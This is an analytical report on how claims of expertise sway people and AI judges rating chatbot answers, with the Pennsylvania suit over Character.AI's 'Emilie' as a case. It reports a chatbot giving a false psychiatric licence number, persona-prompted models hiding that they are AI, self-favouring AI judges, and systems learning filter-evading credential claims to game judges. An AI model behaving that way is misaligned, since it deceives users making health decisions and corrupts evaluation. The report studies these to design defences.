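A true credential can be evidence that an answer is right, so hiding it could make evaluators less accurate. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* tested for this loss of accuracy by having reviewers judge 530 conference submissions both with and without authors' names. The two sets of ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well, and neither predicted the quality of accepted talks.

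The names therefore seem to have added little useful information. Publication is an imperfect test because journals may also favour well-known authors, but that bias should have helped the reviewers who saw the names. The result applies to people who could assess the submissions. Someone who can't assess an answer has less to lose by relying on a credential, and hiding it would hurt them more.

This objection hardly applies when raters compare two chatbot answers. Neither chatbot is a clinical pharmacologist, so deleting "As a clinical pharmacologist" removes no true information about who wrote the answer. The objection does apply if a pharmacist checked one of the answers, or if only one chatbot consulted a medical database.

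A rule that hides claims of expertise also has to apply to everyone. The researchers at *Functional Ecology* argue against letting authors choose whether to be anonymous, because those who gain most from being identified are the least likely to choose anonymity. A leaderboard that let developers decide whether to remove their chatbots' claims of expertise would have the same problem.

### Anonymous leaderboards

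Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, lets visitors who don't prefer either of two answers vote for a tie or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). It shows the names of the two systems only after the vote, so a famous company's name can't influence a voter directly, but a sentence in the answer claiming expertise still can.

Voters can also ask a system for its name, which is how *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 private models from ten providers. Chatbot Arena discards votes in conversations where a model reveals its identity. It could use similar software to flag answers that claim a professional qualification. Discarding votes on those answers would remove the claim's influence, while keeping and labelling them would let researchers estimate its size.

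Anonymity doesn't make people read carefully. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller leaderboard that counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. In its first round, it threw out 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) because they failed its checks. A hurried voter is probably more likely to choose based on the opening words.

Writing style can still reveal the source. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that software could identify with high accuracy which model had written a text. Even among four sizes of model from the same Qwen family, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People may be much worse at this, since the laypeople tested by Shekar and colleagues could not tell AI answers from doctors'. But Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names after every vote, so regular visitors could learn each model's style.

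Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing the models' names. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers. When the researchers showed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell by 0.094 positions.

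A judge may show this bias because it recognises its own style, or because it makes the same mistakes when judging that it made when writing. Neither is deference to expertise, and the remedy for both is to use judges from other developers.

Names can matter more in other settings. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude preferred its own texts 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with accurate labels. Hiding names from AI judges takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the names often make no difference.

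### Deleting claims from the text

A source label is easy to hide because it sits outside the answer, but hiding a self-claim requires editing the answer itself. A developer could have a language model delete phrases such as "As a clinical pharmacologist" before raters see the answers, then check a sample of the edits by hand.

The developer would also need to remove claims of expertise from the answers that the reward model scores later. Otherwise the reward model would learn from text without these claims and then score text with them, and its scores would be hard to predict. If the developer edits both sets of text, the claim earns no reward, but training doesn't discourage it either. In the earlier example, a chatbot that made the claim in 1% of its answers before training would still make it in about 1% afterwards. To get rid of the claim, the developer would have to add a separate penalty.

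Expert style is much harder to remove. A developer could have a model rewrite every answer in plain language, but replacing a precise medical term may change the advice, and the rewriting model may correct the answer's mistakes or add new ones. Raters would then be judging a different answer from the one the chatbot wrote.

### Rating first and seeing the source afterwards

Another option is to have evaluators rate an answer without its source, then show them the source and let them revise the rating. The developer can train on the first rating, while someone who needs to act on the answer can use the second. The difference between the two ratings directly measures how much the source changed the evaluator's mind.

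The conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied did something similar. After reviewers had entered their scores, all of them could see the authors' names while they discussed the papers. Reviewers who had scored blind changed 41 of nearly 1,000 scores. Those who had known the names from the start changed 32, a difference that could be due to chance.

The names had little visible effect once reviewers had settled on a score. That is encouraging if the aim is to protect the first judgement. But people may keep a score to avoid seeming inconsistent, even when the new information ought to change it. A user who has already decided that taking ibuprofen is safe might not reconsider after learning that the warning came from a real pharmacist.

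### Credentials that someone has checked

A website can keep credentials useful by verifying them, such as by looking up a pharmacist's registration and displaying it where only the website can write. Readers then don't have to check it themselves, and someone falsely claiming to be a pharmacist can't get the same effect by typing a title into a display name, as the senders could in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

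An AI system has no licence to verify, but a website could verify that a licensed person approved a particular answer. The approval has to cover that answer and not only the service, since a doctor who tested a chatbot last year has not seen what it wrote today. A digital signature can tie the approval to the answer. The approver's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text, and if the text later changes, the code will no longer match when someone checks it.

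Developers may see little commercial benefit in paying for expert approval, since a label saying that a doctor had revised the answer did not raise ratings in the study by Reis and colleagues. Verifying claims of expertise would make raters' deference more accurate, but it might not make them defer more.

A developer can also have an outside body test a system and publish the result, such as "this version answered 91% of 2,000 questions about drug interactions correctly". Such a result describes the system's performance and doesn't imitate a human title. It is useful only if the test questions resemble what users ask and the developer did not train the system on them.

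### Experts who don't know who hired them

An expert with real credentials can still be biased. Each side in a court case usually chooses and pays its own expert, and jurors know this. In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed that a litigant request an opinion through an intermediary, who finds a qualified expert and pays them to review the case without saying which side asked. The expert then doesn't know which answer would please the client, and the jury still hears the expert's qualifications.

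In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. When one expert was blinded, jurors found that expert more credible, and the odds of a verdict for that side roughly doubled.

Jurors therefore deferred more to experts who had less reason to slant their opinions, which seems sensible. The procedure could still mislead them if a litigant commissioned five blinded opinions and showed the jury the only favourable one, so the jury would need to know how many opinions the litigant had commissioned.

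When specialists check answers for training or for a public test, developers could hide from them which company's system wrote each answer and who is paying for the review.

### An audit with known answers

A developer that hides or verifies claims of expertise still needs to know whether its evaluators defer to the ones that get through. It can test this by mixing questions whose answers specialists have settled into the evaluators' normal work. The developer writes one right and one wrong answer to each question, then adds a claim of expertise to a random half of the right answers and a random half of the wrong ones. Each evaluator says whether they would accept the answer they see.

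The tester fits the equation

accepted = a + b × right + c × claim + d × (right × claim),

where "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "claim" is 1 if the answer has the claim. Averaging over many judgements turns each coefficient into a difference in percentage points:

- a is how often people accept a wrong answer with no claim.
- b is how much more often they accept a right answer with no claim, so it measures how well they can verify.
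- c is how much the claim raises acceptance of wrong answers.
- d is how much more, or less, the claim does for right answers than for wrong ones.

The effect of the claim on right answers is c + d. Here are some invented results.

| Evaluators | Wrong, no claim | Right, no claim | Wrong, with claim | Right, with claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople | 50% | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Pharmacists | 20% | 85% | 22% | 87% |

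For the laypeople, being right adds 2 points (b) and the claim of expertise adds 10 (c), so the claim matters five times as much. For the pharmacists, being right adds 65 points and the claim adds 2. In both groups d is zero, because the claim helps right and wrong answers equally.

A positive d with a c near zero or below would instead mean that the claim was making the laypeople more accurate. For example, the claim might make them check more carefully, as Wang and colleagues suggested can happen with AI judges. Their acceptance of wrong answers might then fall to 45% while their acceptance of right ones still rose to 62%, giving a c of −5 and a d of 15.

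Random assignment avoids the problem that Tomkins and colleagues had with real authors. The tester can also vary a source label, a self-claim and an expert style separately, to learn which of these people defer to. Each answer would then have eight versions, but estimating the average effect of all three features would take no more judgements than estimating one, since every judgement helps to estimate all three. Some answers should carry a neutral sentence instead of a claim, because adding any sentence might change the ratings, as adding any label seemed to in the financial experiment.

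Detecting a c of 10 points would take about 770 judgements of wrong answers, half of them with the claim. Detecting a d of 10 points would take about 3,000 judgements in total, because d is a difference between two differences. A developer could therefore measure c for a group of raters but rarely for a single rater.

The versions with and without the claim have to run at the same time, because voting habits can change. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Within the same pair, votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 points a month. Over six months, that would add about 10 points, as much as the effect of the claim on the laypeople in the example. Choices between the two models were much steadier, with no trend in 2024 in how often the stronger one won.

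Researchers have already used parts of this design. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) gives more results from Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary passages. AI judges chose the AI-written passage 49.4% of the time without labels and 64.1% of the time when it was falsely labeled as human-written. The passages have no right answer, so nothing like b or d could be estimated from the experiment.

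A large c shows that false claims of expertise would mislead evaluators, but it doesn't show that evaluators would misuse real credentials. To test that, the tester could tell evaluators how often credentialed and uncredentialed sources are right, for example 82% and 58% of the time, and check whether their confidence in each answer matches those rates.

### A chatbot with a false licence number

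On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie", whose profile described it as a doctor of psychiatry and the user as its patient.

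The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. It said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London and had a British registration. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave a licence number, which the state says is not valid. By 17 April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

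A licence number is the easiest claim of expertise to check, because anyone can look it up. The case shows that this helps little if users don't do it. It took an employee of the state agency that issues licences to check the number, and the character was still available when he found it.

The state wants the court to order the company to stop. It relies on its Medical Practice Act, which bans practising medicine without a licence and lets a court intervene without proof of harm. The state therefore doesn't have to show that a user followed bad advice, but it must persuade the court that a company can practise medicine through a chatbot.

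Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but told Engadget that its users' characters are fictional and meant for entertainment (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). It said every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person, and that users should not rely on characters for professional advice.

A disclaimer is also a source label, and here it contradicts the character's own claim. Users who asked for a medieval wizard will probably believe the disclaimer. But a user who describes symptoms of depression, asks whether the doctor is licensed and receives a licence number has a specific reason to think this character is an exception. The company's reply gives no evidence of which message such users believe. An experiment could test this by randomly varying the disclaimer and asking people whether they thought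 the character had a licence.

Another open question, noted in AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026), is whether a federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for their users' posts also covers chatbots. Character.AI is a difficult case because a user creates the character but the company's model produces its replies. The National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026), published two weeks after the state sued, still treated the main legal theory as undecided. If the court accepts that theory, disclaimers may not protect a company whose chatbots offer assessments and present false licence numbers.

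The problem extends beyond one company. In *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, White (2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA got chatbots on five websites to claim they were licensed to practise medicine in Pennsylvania. The journalists prompted the chatbots, so the test does not show how often ordinary users encounter such claims.

### Laws and company rules

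Pennsylvania is applying a law written for human doctors, but California has a more direct one, AB 489. According to AP, it lets state agencies sanction AI systems that present themselves as health professionals. It extends existing rules on professional titles to the companies that develop or deploy the systems, and covers both what the system writes and how the company advertises it. A regulator can therefore act on a chatbot's claim to be a health professional without arguing about whether it practised medicine.

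A narrower law that Nevada passed in 2025 bars companies from stating, or programming an AI system to state, that the system can provide professional mental health care. A bill similar to California's was pending in New York when AP reported on the Pennsylvania case in May 2026. These laws concern health care, so they would not stop a chatbot from calling itself a certified financial planner.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to give people tailored medical or legal advice without the involvement of a licensed professional, a rule that restricts the advice rather than claims of expertise. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not lie and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name and personality. A false licence number would normally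 break the rule against lying. But role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying under the constitution, which leaves some of the difficulty seen with "Emilie" in telling when a user has stopped playing.

Even under a well-enforced ban on claiming expertise, a chatbot could sound like an expert, for example by discussing symptoms as a psychiatrist would. A law against sounding knowledgeable would also prohibit good answers.

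Partial enforcement reduces the number of false claims but can make each remaining one more damaging. In the earlier example with a thousand sources, 200 falsely claimed a credential, and a claimant's answer was right about 73% of the time. If enforcement cuts those 200 to 50, a claimant's answer is right about 79% of the time. Users are better off on average, but they also have more reason to believe the false claims that remain.

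### Chatbots in professional roles

A ban also requires someone to test whether chatbots obey it, and the result depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested models told to act as particular professionals. The researchers asked each one four questions about where its expertise came from and counted how often the model disclosed that it was an AI.

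| Role | First question | Average of all four questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

Without a professional role, the models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of replies. They were therefore able to disclose it, and the role changed whether they did. A developer who tested the models only without a role would conclude there was no problem, although another company could create one with a single instruction.

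Testing only one profession could also be misleading, because some models disclosed at least 55 points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. This may be because training data contain more warnings about financial advice, but the figures don't show the cause.

A chatbot that fails to mention it is an AI does something less serious than one that invents a licence, and a user who asks a "neurosurgeon" about its training may want it to stay in the role. An audit of false credentials should therefore count separately how often the chatbot says it is an AI, avoids the question, or claims a qualification. It should also include users who say they need the answer for a real medical decision, since role-play doesn't excuse misleading them.

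### Paid raters, users and AI judges

Paid raters are the easiest group to protect by hiding claims of expertise, because their employer controls everything they see and they have no treatment decision to make. Developers should also penalize false credentials during training, and they don't need experts to detect them. A rater who can't tell whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure tablet can still tell that an answer calls its author a pharmacologist, and the developer knows this is false.

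Hiding the source would often be a mistake for ordinary users, who need to know that they are talking to an AI system and whether a qualified person has checked the answer. They also can't hide a chatbot's claims of expertise from themselves, because they have to read the claims to know what to ignore. Banning false credentials and having the website verify claims are more useful, because neither depends on users doing the checking. An answer pasted into a chat with a friend or shown on another website would still lose its verification unless the verification was attached to the text.

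AI judges are the easiest to test. A developer can show a judge the same answer with and without a claim of expertise thousands of times, and repeat the audit whenever the judge changes. The developer can also hide source labels automatically and have a separate model delete claims of expertise from the text. Instructions to ignore authority are less dependable, since the warning Wang and colleagues tried hardly helped one of their five models in chemistry.

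AI judges also create a risk that human raters are less likely to pose. Developers who know which AI judge will score their system can train it on that judge's verdicts, and the system may learn to make whatever claims of expertise raise its score. Deleting known phrases would then push the system towards claims that the filter misses, such as "in my years on the ward". The filter and the audit questions would have to change as the answers did, and a panel of human specialists would need to judge some answers to find claims that both had missed.
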